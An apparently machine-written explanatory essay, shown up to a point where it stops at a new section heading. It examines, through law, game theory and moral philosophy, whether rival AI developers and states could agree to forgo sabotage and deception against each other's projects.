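# Can rival AI developers and states agree on limits to methods such as sabotage or deception?

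## The question and the terms it needs

Companies and governments that develop advanced artificial intelligence compete with one another and disagree about who should control the most capable systems, what those systems should do and how fast to build them. A limit on methods is a written or tacit rule on how rivals may pursue their aims, whatever those aims are. A ban on sabotaging or deceiving competitors would be such a rule, though it would not resolve the disagreements about aims.

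Suppose two developers, A and B, work in rival states. A believes that B's government would use a powerful AI system to entrench its own rule for good. B believes that A is reckless and will release a system that nobody can control. Each regards the other's success as a disaster, and neither expects to change the other's mind. A has a contact at a firm that supplies software to B's data centres, and could use that contact to sabotage them. B knows that A's planners set their schedule by B's published results, and could mislead them by publishing false ones.

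Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's AI project, including its equipment, data, software or training runs (the long computations that produce a model). A commits sabotage if it uses the contact to corrupt the data on which B is training a model. Deception is deliberately causing a rival to believe something false, by statement, forgery or concealment. B deceives A if it publishes forged test results so that A thinks B is a year behind. Keeping silent is not in itself deception, so B may decline to announce a new data centre, but disguising the building as a warehouse would be deception. Espionage is secretly obtaining a rival's information without damaging anything, as A would do by copying B's design documents. The three need separate names because a rule could forbid sabotage and deception without forbidding espionage.

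Suppose A and B promise each other not to use sabotage or deception. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For instance, A's inspectors might compare the computing equipment B has declared with what is in B's buildings. Attribution means establishing who carried out a hostile act and whether anyone ordered it. When one of B's training runs fails, B has to find out whether the cause was a technical fault, a criminal, an employee of A acting alone, or A's leadership. Reciprocity means keeping a limit on condition that the rival keeps it too, so it works only as well as A can observe what B does. A might also keep the limit whether or not B does, treating it as a side-constraint. The philosopher Robert Nozick used this term for a limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, as opposed to a goal the agent weighs against others.

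### Firms in one country, firms in two, and states

How much A and B need a promise from each other depends on whether they answer to a common authority. Two firms in one country answer to the same courts, but A and B are in different countries and answer to different ones. States have no common court that can compel them against their will.

The law already forbids firms in the same country from doing much of what a limit on methods would rule out. In the United States, the main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its text on govinfo makes it a crime to intentionally damage a "protected computer" without authorisation by sending a program or command. Protected computers include those used in interstate or foreign commerce, as Berris explains in *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023). A commercial AI developer's data centre would surely qualify, so planting code to ruin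 a competitor's training run is a federal crime. The statute also covers intruders who break in on purpose and cause damage through recklessness, so a spy can be liable for damage they didn't intend.

The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) sets out what US prosecutors must prove under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers theft of trade secrets. The offender must take a trade secret, obtain it by "fraud, artifice, or deception", or copy, alter or destroy it without authorisation. The offender must also intend someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and must know or intend that the owner will be harmed. An individual faces up to ten years in prison. A company faces a fine of up to $5 million, twice the gain or loss, or three times the secret's value, whichever is greatest. Three times the value of a leading AI model's design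 could far exceed $5 million. If the offender knows or intends that the theft will benefit a foreign government, the maximum prison term rises to fifteen years, and the benefit can be strategic or reputational as well as economic. Since 2016 owners have also been able to sue, and they can seek double damages if the theft was wilful and malicious.

The law covers deception less fully than sabotage. The federal wire fraud statute carries up to twenty years in prison, but it concerns schemes to defraud, typically to get money or property by false pretences. B's forged test results fit that wording poorly, because they would waste A's time and distort its judgement without taking its money or property. So even within one country, a promise between firms not to mislead each other could add something to the law, while a promise not to sabotage would largely repeat it.

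The law also restricts how a victim may respond. Laws against hacking ostensibly make it a crime to "hack back" at an attacker, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service report, *Cybercrime and the Law*. A sabotaged firm has to go to the police or the courts and may not retaliate in kind. Because the state punishes attackers, firms under the same legal system have much less need of reciprocity.

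This arrangement weakens across borders, partly because of how the statutes are worded. In *United States v. Ivanov* (2001), a federal court in Connecticut held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applied to a man working from a computer in Russia, because the machines he allegedly broke into were in Connecticut and the harm occurred there. The Economic Espionage Act is narrower. It applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is a US national or organisation, or if an act furthering the crime takes place in the United States.

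The larger difficulty is bringing the defendant to court. Berris points to national sovereignty, diplomatic obstacles and the absence of extradition treaties with some countries, including Russia. Peter Levashov, a Russian who ran networks of hijacked computers, pleaded guilty in a US court in 2018, but only because he had gone on holiday to Spain, which arrested and extradited him. An engineer at B who sabotaged A and then stayed in their home country would face little risk of arrest and extradition, and even less if B's government approved of the sabotage. US prosecutors have charged Chinese military personnel with hacking the credit bureau Equifax, but the charges alone do not bring them to court.

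One way to fill this gap is to ask the firms to regulate themselves. Before the US and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, US officials suggested that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Such a pledge would depend on each firm's willingness to keep it and on pressure from its own government, since firms in one country could not easily sue firms in the other.

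At the September summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a line of communication for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that they include no means of enforcement or verification. Their scope also depends on what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text would cover a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion. In the terms above, stealing a model is espionage, while an intrusion may be espionage or sabotage depending on what the intruder does. Agreeing to discuss such events so far does not commit either government to refrain from causing them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings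 Institution, a US think tank, told the same newspaper that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Why rivals may break a rule that both prefer

Where no court can punish a breach, each rival has to work out what it would gain by cheating. The standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off when they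 both confess than if they had both stayed silent.

For two rivals, A and B, restraint corresponds to silence in the prisoner's dilemma, and sabotage to confession. If B holds back, A gains by sabotaging B without being sabotaged in return. If B sabotages A, A does better to sabotage B too than to let B pull ahead. The same reasoning applies to B, so both sabotage and end up with damaged projects, although each would have preferred that both projects stay intact.

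That last preference is essential, because the encyclopedia's definition for unequal players requires each of them to prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. A and B may not both have that preference. A developer that is far behind might want everyone's training runs to keep failing, especially if it thinks the leader's success would be a catastrophe. Such a developer faces no dilemma, because it wants to sabotage and would gain nothing it values from mutual restraint. A limit on methods therefore requires two parties who each have a project worth protecting.

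When the dilemma does hold, repetition can change the outcome. If A and B expect to face each other repeatedly, A can answer sabotage with sabotage and restraint with restraint, so B would lose the benefits of later cooperation by breaching now. Among fully rational players, this works only if they don't know which round is the last. In a known final round they have nothing further to lose, so both cheat. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, both cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of unknown length, except near the end. Even a slight suspicion that the other player is not strictly rational can make cooperation worthwhile. If the end is uncertain, restraint can benefit fully rational players too, provided that another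 round is likely enough and the gain from a single breach is not too large.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies this reasoning to two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI able to substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. When the expected gain from accelerating exceeds the shared risk of catastrophe, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is greater, mutual caution becomes stable, but each country will still accelerate if it believes the other is doing so. The model covers speed and not sabotage, so its results do not transfer directly to limits on methods, but two of its points are relevant. Punishment deters only if a country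 can detect the breach, and the arrival of AGI ends the game, so the rivals may face a last round after all.

### Stopping a rival, or limiting how to compete

A rule against sabotage is easy to confuse with an agreement to stop or delay AI itself. The "rival AI deployment problem" helps to separate them. In this problem, an actor has highly convincing evidence that a rival will probably (above 75 per cent, in the original statement) be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and the actor fears for its values or interests. The actor has three possible responses.

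The actor can acquiesce, which avoids a conflict but leaves the rival free to deploy its system on its own terms, perhaps with poor safety precautions. It can instead seek an agreement, before deployment, on when the rival may deploy and for what purposes. Such an agreement would probably also require proof that the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. The parties would then have to convince each other that they were complying, which could mean opening data centres to inspection and tracking chips and researchers. Or the actor can threaten coercion through sanctions, clandestine operations or, at the extreme, military strikes. Coercion needs nobody's consent, but it may only delay a determined rival and it risks escalation.

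A limit on methods covers much less than an agreement of this kind. Under a ban on sabotage and deception, B may still build at any pace and for any purpose, and A may still try to finish sooner. A's government may still impose sanctions or restrict chip sales, and gives up only covert coercion that works by damage or deceit. Such a limit should be easier to reach because negotiators would not have to settle what advanced AI is for. But if B comes close to building a system that A regards as a disaster, A will have given up one of its few means of stopping B, in return only for B's promise to leave A's own project alone.

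The two kinds of agreement can also support each other. An agreement on deployment depends on declarations about chips, training runs and safety tests, and those declarations are of little use if the parties feel free to lie. So a ban on deception could come first and last even if talks on deployment failed.

There are four main views on whether A and B should make such a bargain and whether it would hold. The first is that rivals can agree on methods without agreeing on aims, since each can gain from the other's restraint. The second is that some methods are wrong whether or not anyone has agreed to give them up. Sceptics reply that no limit will hold when there is a decisive prize, meaning a lead so large that the winner no longer needs its rivals' future cooperation. Advocates of deterrence would deliberately keep sabotage available, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal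 that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The disagreement is largely about whether forbidden methods can be distinguished from permitted ones in writing, whether one side can check the other's declarations, whether a victim can trace sabotage to a rival's decision, and whether hostile rivals have kept similar limits before.

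## The view that rivals can agree on methods without agreeing on aims

Two parties who want opposite futures can both keep to a ban on sabotage, and the case for a bargain between them starts from this fact. Philosophers and political theorists have developed the idea in several ways, and game theorists have more recently expressed it mathematically.

### Constraints and goals

The idea depends on a distinction that Nozick drew in the third chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) between two ways of taking a wrong seriously. One way is to aim for as few such wrongs as possible. A person with this aim may commit the wrong whenever doing so prevents more of the same. Nozick imagined a mob, enraged by a crime, killing and burning its way through part of a town. Punishing an innocent man might calm the mob and so reduce the total number of rights violated. Someone who aims to minimise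 violations would therefore have a reason to punish him.

The alternative is a side-constraint. A person who accepts one rules out every act that violates it, then chooses the remaining act that best serves their goal. Such a person won't punish an innocent man to prevent a riot, even if the riot would do greater harm. Philosophers discuss this result as the paradox of deontology.

Suppose A learns that a third developer is planning ten acts of sabotage, and that A could prevent them all by wrecking that developer's servers. If A's goal is to minimise sabotage, it should attack. B would then have good reason to distrust A, because A might one day decide that damaging B's project would reduce sabotage overall. B could predict A's conduct only by knowing A's forecasts. If A instead accepts a constraint against committing sabotage itself, it has to find another way to stop the third developer,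 and B needs to know only which acts A has ruled out.

Rivals can accept the same constraint on methods while pursuing opposite goals, because the constraint doesn't specify a goal. To agree on a shared goal, they would have to settle which outcomes count, how to weigh them and what is likely to happen, which are the things they disagree about.

Rivals such as A and B can borrow the form of Nozick's side-constraints, but they need their own reasons for adopting them, because his are harder to apply to their case. He held that nobody may sacrifice one person to benefit others, because individuals lead separate lives. A company's training run has no such life to protect. Nozick noted that people often accept a rule of non-aggression between nations, but he thought the case for such a rule was, if anything, stronger between individuals, because outsiders may legitimately intervene to defend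 the people inside a nation. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) raises a further doubt, that Nozick slid from "to some extent" to "entirely". If constraints bind only to some extent, a large enough benefit might override them, and B would have to guess how large a benefit A would consider enough.

### Rules without common ends

The economist Friedrich Hayek offered such a reason in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79). He argued that the members of a large society, unlike those of a small band, cannot agree on one purpose, and that they live in peace because they follow general rules of conduct that apply whatever each of them is trying to achieve. Most of these rules are prohibitions, such as those against theft and fraud. A shopkeeper and a customer can both gain from a trade even if each disapproves of how the other will use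 the money or goods. But Hayek was writing about societies with courts, and A and B have no court in common.

In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the international relations theorist Hedley Bull asked how order can exist among states with no government above them. Part of his answer was what he called rules of coexistence, which restrict the use of violence, require states to keep their agreements, and require each state to respect the others' authority over their own territory and people. States with hostile ideologies can accept such rules because each wants to survive, to rely on others' promises and to keep what it has. Bull treated rules for cooperating on wider goals separately because they need more agreement.

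The political theorist Terry Nardin made a similar distinction in *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983). In what he called a purposive association, members join to pursue a shared purpose, as in a military alliance. In a practical association, members may have different or incompatible purposes, but they all observe certain practices, such as the rules of diplomacy. A and B would need only a practical association to ban sabotage, whereas a joint research programme on AI safety would make them a purposive one, which would fail if they couldn't agree on what counts as safe.

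Bull's argument still requires the rivals to have some interests in common. Each must have a project worth protecting and expect to go on existing beside the other. A state that expects to absorb its neighbour next year has little need for rules of coexistence.

### Methods that destroy later trust

These accounts explain why rivals might want rules, but are less specific about which methods the rules should forbid. Immanuel Kant gave a list in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay laid out like a treaty. Its sixth preliminary article forbids a state at war from committing acts that would "make mutual trust impossible during a future peace", in the translation used in *Kant’s Spies* (Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez, 2025). Kant listed employing assassins and poisoners, breaching a surrender and inciting treason, and he added the use of spies in his explanation of the article. In *The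 Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he also ruled out using a state's subjects to spread false reports.

Kant argued that enemies must keep some trust in each other's way of thinking even during a war, because otherwise they cannot make peace and the war becomes one of extermination. He also thought that states would not long confine methods that destroy this trust to wartime, and that using them in peacetime would destroy the peace. His argument can persuade parties with opposed aims because it relies only on what each will later need from the other. If a developer publishes forged test results this year, its rivals have less reason to believe it next year when it truthfully reports that its newest system is dangerous.

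Scholars disagree about how much of Kant's case depends on trust. Toni Erskine argues that his objection to spying comes mainly from his general ethics, in which deceiving people uses them merely as means. She considers the point about trust secondary. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez reply that trust is perhaps the central part of the argument. On their reading, Kant's article gives even a government indifferent to his ethics a reason for restraint, if it eventually wants peace with its rival. The modern law of war contains a narrower rule against perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack.

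The philosopher Sissela Bok revived Kant's approach near the end of the Cold War. In *A Strategy for Peace* (1989), she proposed constraints on violence, deceit, betrayal and secrecy that she argued governments could accept without sharing a religion or an ideology. She observed that the major moral traditions all limit violence, deceit and betrayal in some way, since no community can survive if its members freely attack, lie to and betray one another. Secrecy is often legitimate, so Bok objected only to excessive secrecy, partly because it hides the other three. For A and B, the constraint on violence corresponds roughly to a ban on sabotage, and the constraint on betrayal would forbid breaking the agreement itself. The constraint on secrecy goes further than a ban on deception because it can also apply to a developer that merely keeps silent.

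### Prudence and principle

Two rivals might both sign a ban on sabotage but have different reasons for keeping it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished a modus vivendi from an overlapping consensus. A modus vivendi is like a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. They draft it so that neither currently gains by breaking it, but either would pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions or philosophies accept the same political principles as right, each for reasons from their own outlook.

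Rawls illustrated the contrast with Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so because neither side could prevail, and either would have stopped if it had become dominant.

An agreement on principle should therefore last when power shifts. If A refrains from sabotage only because it fears retaliation, it loses that reason once it has protected its data centres well enough to make retaliation harmless. If A thinks sabotage is wrong, stronger defences don't remove its reason to refrain. But both attitudes produce the same conduct while the rivals are evenly matched, so B could learn little from years of restraint by A about what A would do with a large lead. B could learn more from occasions when A could have committed sabotage undetected and chose not to, but B would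 rarely hear about those.

A modus vivendi can develop into a firmer commitment. Rawls described how people who first accept liberal principles as a truce may come to value them after living under them and seeing others keep them. He was writing about citizens of one constitutional state over a long period. Developers who expect a decisive contest within a few years have much less time, so A and B would probably have to start with a modus vivendi and design it for rivals who might break it.

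### Safe Pareto improvements

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. To recognise one, the parties normally have to know what would happen without it, and rivals often disagree about that. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the example of Chicken, a game in which each of two players can dare or swerve, and both do worst if both dare. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves looks fair, but neither player sees it as a gain if each expects the other to swerve. Each also has a motive to claim that it expects to win, even if it doesn't.

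A safe Pareto improvement gets round this disagreement because it leaves every party at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines it as a transformation of the parties' strategies that never lowers any party's payoff and, for some strategies, raises at least one party's. The paper gives the example of two parties who would by default go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of the territory as it would have had in the war, and both would avoid the damage of fighting.

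Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for parties who send representatives to act for them. The parties may jointly tell the representatives to consider only some of the available strategies, and to value outcomes differently from the parties themselves. The first instruction limits methods. The second keeps the representatives from bargaining differently under that limit, for example by telling them to treat defeat in a mild contest as seriously as defeat in a war. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines a version closer to an ordinary treaty, which it calls disarmament. Players promise not to take certain actions, and others can detect a breach by observing play.

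Suppose that A and B are bargaining over access to scarce advanced chips. The talks fail with probability 0.3, and if they do, each side sabotages the other's data centres and each suffers a loss of 10. Each side's expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Now suppose they agree that if talks fail, they will instead cut off each other's access to certain software and services for six months, which would lose each side 4. Both still make the same demands, so talks still fail with probability 0.3. Each side's expected loss falls to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, a reduction of 1.8.

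A and B don't have to agree on who deserves the chips to make that saving. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between advanced AI systems, considers this one of the main attractions of safe Pareto improvements. In its research agenda, the Center lists single combat as a possible historical precedent and suggests that AI systems might agree to honour the result of a simulated war when bargaining fails.

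The approach needs a conflict in which both sides can lose. In a constant-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so no change can help both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if the players can also make contracts with an outside party, safe Pareto improvements exist in essentially every game that is not constant-sum. A and B may have opposite views about who should control advanced AI and still both prefer to keep their data centres undamaged. That shared preference creates room for a deal, although finding one may be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that under some specific assumptions the search is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

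### When cheaper clashes become more common

In the chip example, the saving of 1.8 assumes that neither side changes its demands. But because a milder clash is less frightening, either side may demand more and let talks fail more often. Counting only the costs of clashes, the saving disappears if the probability of a clash reaches 0.75, because 0.75 × 4 = 3, the expected cost before the agreement. At any lower probability, each side still saves something. But if A's bolder demands also make B concede an extra 1, B breaks even at a probability of only 0.5.

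The game of Chicken shows how this can happen. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose the players are in an equilibrium where each dares just often enough that the other does equally well by daring or swerving. The table compares this game with a version in which only the payoff when both dare is less bad, and with the agreement the paper constructs.

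| | Original game | Only the clash made milder | The paper's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 3 each | 4 each |
| Probability that a player dares | 1/6 | 2/5 | 1/6 |
| Probability that both dare | 3% | 16% | 3% |
| Expected payoff to each | 2.67 | 2.20 | 3.83 |

Making only the clash milder leaves both players worse off in this equilibrium, because clashes become nearly six times as common. The agreement avoids this by moving every payoff halfway towards 5. This halves all the differences between payoffs, so a player who would have dared before has the same reason to dare now. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people play two games with the same structure in the same way.

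To produce these payoffs, the players first play a symbolic round, in which each might write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They have already committed to real actions and payments that depend on what they write. If only the first player writes "dare", the second makes a large concession that it would never make by default. The concession gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, and the first then pays back 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they really clash with a probability of 5/12, which is set to give each an average of −2. The agreement reduces real conflict but does not eliminate it, and it relies on binding promises and payments that A and B would struggle to enforce across a border.

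The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the temptation to raise demands to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It considers two conditions that a party might insist on before joining. Under "participation independence", a party's demands must be the same as if its rival had stayed out of the agreement. Under "foreknowledge independence", they must be the same as if the party had known beforehand that its rival would stay out. A party could meet the first condition but fail the second. For example, it might expect its rival to join and demand 60 per cent whether or not the rival does, but it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known the rival would stay out. The agenda leaves open which condition rivals should require.

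DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions each party does best by joining, even if it cares only about its own payoff. The players in their model are computer programs that can read each other's code exactly, so each can check how the other would have behaved in other circumstances. The players must also expect that rivals who refuse to join won't punish those who do. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists both assumptions among those it wants to relax or understand better. Governments and companies cannot read each other's intentions in this way, and B cannot observe what A would have demanded without the agreement. B could count how often talks break down after the agreement starts, but major AI developers may clash too rarely for B to detect a change before much of the damage has happened. The proof therefore shows that rivals with opposed aims can both gain from a limit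 on methods, but not that A and B could keep their demands fixed.

### Disputes over theft and secrecy

A critic might object that any list of forbidden methods already favors some moral views over others. Nozick derived constraints from rights, so people who disagree about rights will disagree about constraints too. Suppose B trains a model on answers it bought from A's commercial chatbot. A might call this theft of years of work, while B sees it as learning from a product it paid for. Or suppose A withholds a test result that reveals a dangerous capability. A regards the result as a trade secret, while B's government thinks people exposed to a danger are entitled to know about it.

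The history of thought about espionage supports the critic. Kant grouped spies with poisoners. A century and a half earlier, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had insisted that enemies must keep their promises to one another, but he held that the general consent of nations made spying lawful. Thomas Hobbes thought rulers needed spies because no common power could make their neighbours keep the peace. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez argue that Kant overlooked that espionage could strengthen trust between nations. This could happen, for instance, if A's spies found that B was telling the truth about its progress.

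One reply is that A and B can agree on which acts to forbid without agreeing on a theory of property. Both would recognise deliberately corrupted training data as damage, whether they see data as private property or as a national resource. They could forbid damaging each other's computers and forging test results, and leave out of the agreement espionage and the use of each other's products. In Nardin's terms, they need common practices but can follow them for different reasons.

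This reply works for the clearest cases, but acts the agreement leaves out can still endanger it. If rival A believes that rival B has stolen its best model, A may see sabotaging the copy as recovering its own property, while B will see it as a breach. Differences over values therefore narrow what the rivals can agree on and make even that less secure, though they don't rule out agreement.

### Limits that favour the leader

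Another objection is that a ban on sabotage protects whoever is ahead, so a developer that is behind may not want one. Suppose that finishing first is worth 100 to either developer, and that without sabotage A has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first and B has a 30 per cent chance. If both commit sabotage, their chances become equal, but each suffers damage worth 15. With the ban, A can expect 70 and B can expect 30. Without it, each can expect 50 − 15 = 35. B does better without the ban, so a bare promise of mutual restraint is not a Pareto improvement and therefore cannot be a safe Pareto improvement.

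The result depends on how well each side can sabotage the other. A leader with more money and more skilled staff may also be the better saboteur. If open sabotage raised A's chance to 80 per cent, B could expect only 20 − 15 = 5 without the ban, so B would gain a lot from the ban. The developers may also be unsure who is ahead. If B thinks it is equally likely to be leading or trailing, its expected payoff is 50 with the ban (the average of 70 and 30) and 35 without it. A ban is therefore easier to agree on early, before it is clear who is ahead.

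Where everyone can see who is ahead, A can offer B something in return. In the original example, A gains 35 from the ban and B loses 5, so any transfer worth between 5 and 35 leaves both better off. The transfer could be money, access to chips or a share in the benefits of the finished system. A could also accept rules that mainly burden the leader. A ban on deception might be one such rule if A had planned to disguise the size of its lead.

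Compensation becomes harder as the prize grows. If finishing first is worth 1,000 and nothing else changes, B can expect 300 with the ban and 485 without it. A would have to pay B at least 185 to get its agreement, although ending the sabotage still saves the two only 30 in total. A may be unable to pay that much before it has won, and B would have to trust A to pay afterwards.

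## The view that some methods are wrong whether or not rivals agree

If A cannot offer B enough to accept a ban on sabotage, they will not reach an agreement, and mutual gain gives B no reason to hold back. B may still have a moral reason to do so. Some philosophers hold that certain ways of fighting are wrong even against a dangerous enemy who has promised nothing. Others think that many of the duties to avoid such methods apply only while the enemy follows the same rules.

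### Hostility and its proper object

In *War and Massacre* (1972), the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended limits on warfare that do not depend on any agreement. Writing during the Vietnam War, he contrasted utilitarians, who judge an act by its consequences, with absolutists, who give priority to what they are doing to people. For absolutists, prohibitions on certain acts limit how any goal may be pursued.

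Nagel started from the idea that fighting someone is a relation between persons, so anyone who treats a person with hostility must be able to point to something about that person that makes it appropriate. A soldier may shoot an enemy who is throwing grenades at him, because that attacks the threat itself, but he may not machine-gun the enemy's wife and children to distract him, even if that would work just as well. Nagel called it fighting dirty to attack an opponent through a vulnerable target that has nothing to do with the quarrel. In his example, an election candidate who is convinced that the opponent's victory would be a disaster could force the opponent to withdraw by threatening to reveal that the opponent's wife is an alcoholic. This would be fighting dirty because her drinking is not what makes the opponent dangerous.

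Nagel also suggested, tentatively, that attackers should be able to justify their actions to the victim. A rescuer can tell someone left behind on a sinking ship that there was no other way to save the rest. Nagel thought a torturer could not really tell a prisoner that the pain is necessary because the names of the prisoner's confederates are essential. He conceded that a utilitarian might offer this justification, and that his own suggestion needed more work.

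If A fears the system B is training, the training run is the source of the danger, and disabling it looks rather like stopping the man with the grenades. Nagel's principle more clearly rules out indirect attacks, such as blackmailing one of B's engineers or cutting off a town's electricity to stop one data centre. A's original plan, to work through a contact at a software supplier, would probably count as dirty too, because it uses a company that has no part in the quarrel and could harm its other customers. Sabotaging B's safety tests would probably also count, because the tests are not what makes B's system dangerous. Nagel similarly thought soldiers should spare medical staff, because medics attend to needs that everyone has.

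Deception fits badly with another of Nagel's conditions, that the victim should be able to recognise a hostile act and see that he is its target. B's forged test results work only if A doesn't recognise them as hostile. Covert sabotage also fits badly with this condition when the saboteur wants the damage to look like a technical fault. But a strict reading of the condition would also forbid ambushes and camouflage, which the laws of war allow, so it probably needs narrowing.

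Nagel's prohibition is also less absolute for sabotage and deception than the word "absolutist" suggests. He thought no benefit could justify murder or torture, but that some lesser dirty tactics might become acceptable when the stakes are high enough. Corrupting a rival's data or publishing false figures would presumably count as lesser tactics, unless people were likely to die as a result. His argument therefore gives A and B a strong reason to avoid these methods, but one that other considerations could outweigh.

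### One act of sabotage to prevent five

A side-constraint forbids sabotaging one innocent developer even to prevent five acts of sabotage by others. If sabotage is bad enough to forbid, it is hard to see why someone should allow five acts rather than commit one. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler raised this objection, known as the paradox of deontology, against all such constraints. A rival that accepts a constraint may be easier to trust, but that doesn't show that breaking the constraint would be wrong.

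Nagel answered that absolutism forbids people to commit murder, whatever the consequences, but does not require them to prevent it by any means necessary. This is again the distinction between constraints and goals, and a critic can still ask why anyone should accept the constraint.

Nagel thought it was confused to suspect absolutists of putting their own integrity above other people's lives. Committing murder can damage someone's integrity only if murder is already wrong, so a wish to preserve one's integrity can't be what makes it wrong.

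The philosopher Frances Kamm tried to explain the prohibition by the status of the victim. If morality allowed people to kill one person to stop five murders, everyone would be someone whom others may kill for that purpose. A prohibition makes each person more inviolable, even if more people die as a result. This also helps explain a case that an appeal to minimizing one's own wrongdoing gets wrong. Suppose someone has planted a bomb that will kill five people, regrets it, and can stop it only by killing a bystander. Most people think killing the bystander would still be wrong, even though it would reduce the number of murders the bomber commits from five to one.

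Kamm's answer is harder to extend to a company's computers, which have no such status. Many people who would never kill one person to save five would break an innocent neighbour's window to stop five houses from burning down, and then pay for the glass. If sabotage damages only property, and A compensates the owner, the case for an exception is much stronger than it is for killing. The case is weaker if the damaged system controls a hospital's equipment, or if A has to corrupt and deceive people to reach it.

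### Thresholds and supreme emergencies

Some philosophers avoid the most extreme results by limiting the constraint. Under threshold deontology, which the legal philosopher Michael Moore has defended, a person must keep a constraint unless breaking it would prevent more than a certain amount of harm. Above that threshold, the consequences determine whether the act is right. Nagel's position comes close to this. He thought people should keep to absolutist restrictions unless the reasons for breaking them were "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain", and that even then the act "does not become all right". Lazar (2016), in *Notes to War*, observes that just war theorists have lately given more room to a similar idea, the lesser-evil justification, in which an attacker overrides people's rights but the victims do not lose them.

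Critics object that any threshold for breaking a constraint is arbitrary. If it is 1,000 deaths, someone may not break the constraint to prevent 999 deaths but may break it to prevent 1,000. A defender can reply that the threshold is vague but still meaningful, like the boundary between day and night.

Small probabilities are a bigger problem in the case of AI. Suppose A thinks B's system might kill all 8 billion people, and that sabotaging it would reduce the chance of this by one in a million. Sabotage would then save 8,000 lives in expectation, well above a threshold of 1,000. If only expected harm counts, almost any fear of extinction would justify overriding the constraint against sabotage. Nagel's condition that the reasons be extremely certain prevents this, because A would need strong evidence as well as a very large harm.

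The political philosopher Michael Walzer set stricter conditions in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a state may override the rights of innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Ordinary military defeat does not qualify. Walzer thought that Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities while it faced Nazi Germany alone and had no other effective way to strike back. But he held that the emergency had passed long before the bombing peaked, by which time the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war.

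The threat from a rival's AI could meet Walzer's condition of seriousness if the system were likely to kill whole populations or make a tyranny permanent, but not if it would only make the rival richer or more powerful. Imminence is harder to establish. In the rival AI deployment problem, the actor has good evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, which leaves time for talks, sanctions and better defences. To meet Walzer's conditions, the actor would also need good evidence that deployment would lead to disaster.

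A might answer that if it waits until the danger is imminent, B may already have finished the system and copied it to places A cannot reach. This is a good reason to read "imminent" as "the last chance to act". But B, which thinks A is reckless, can use the same looser reading. If each side believes it faces its last chance, each will claim the exception, and A's sabotage will make B's fear more reasonable.

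Walzer was discussing the deliberate killing of civilians, so sabotage that hurts nobody should need less justification. A would still have to show that the sabotage was likely to work. An attack that delays B by three months and leaves B determined to try again would seldom remove the danger.

### Duties that depend on what others do

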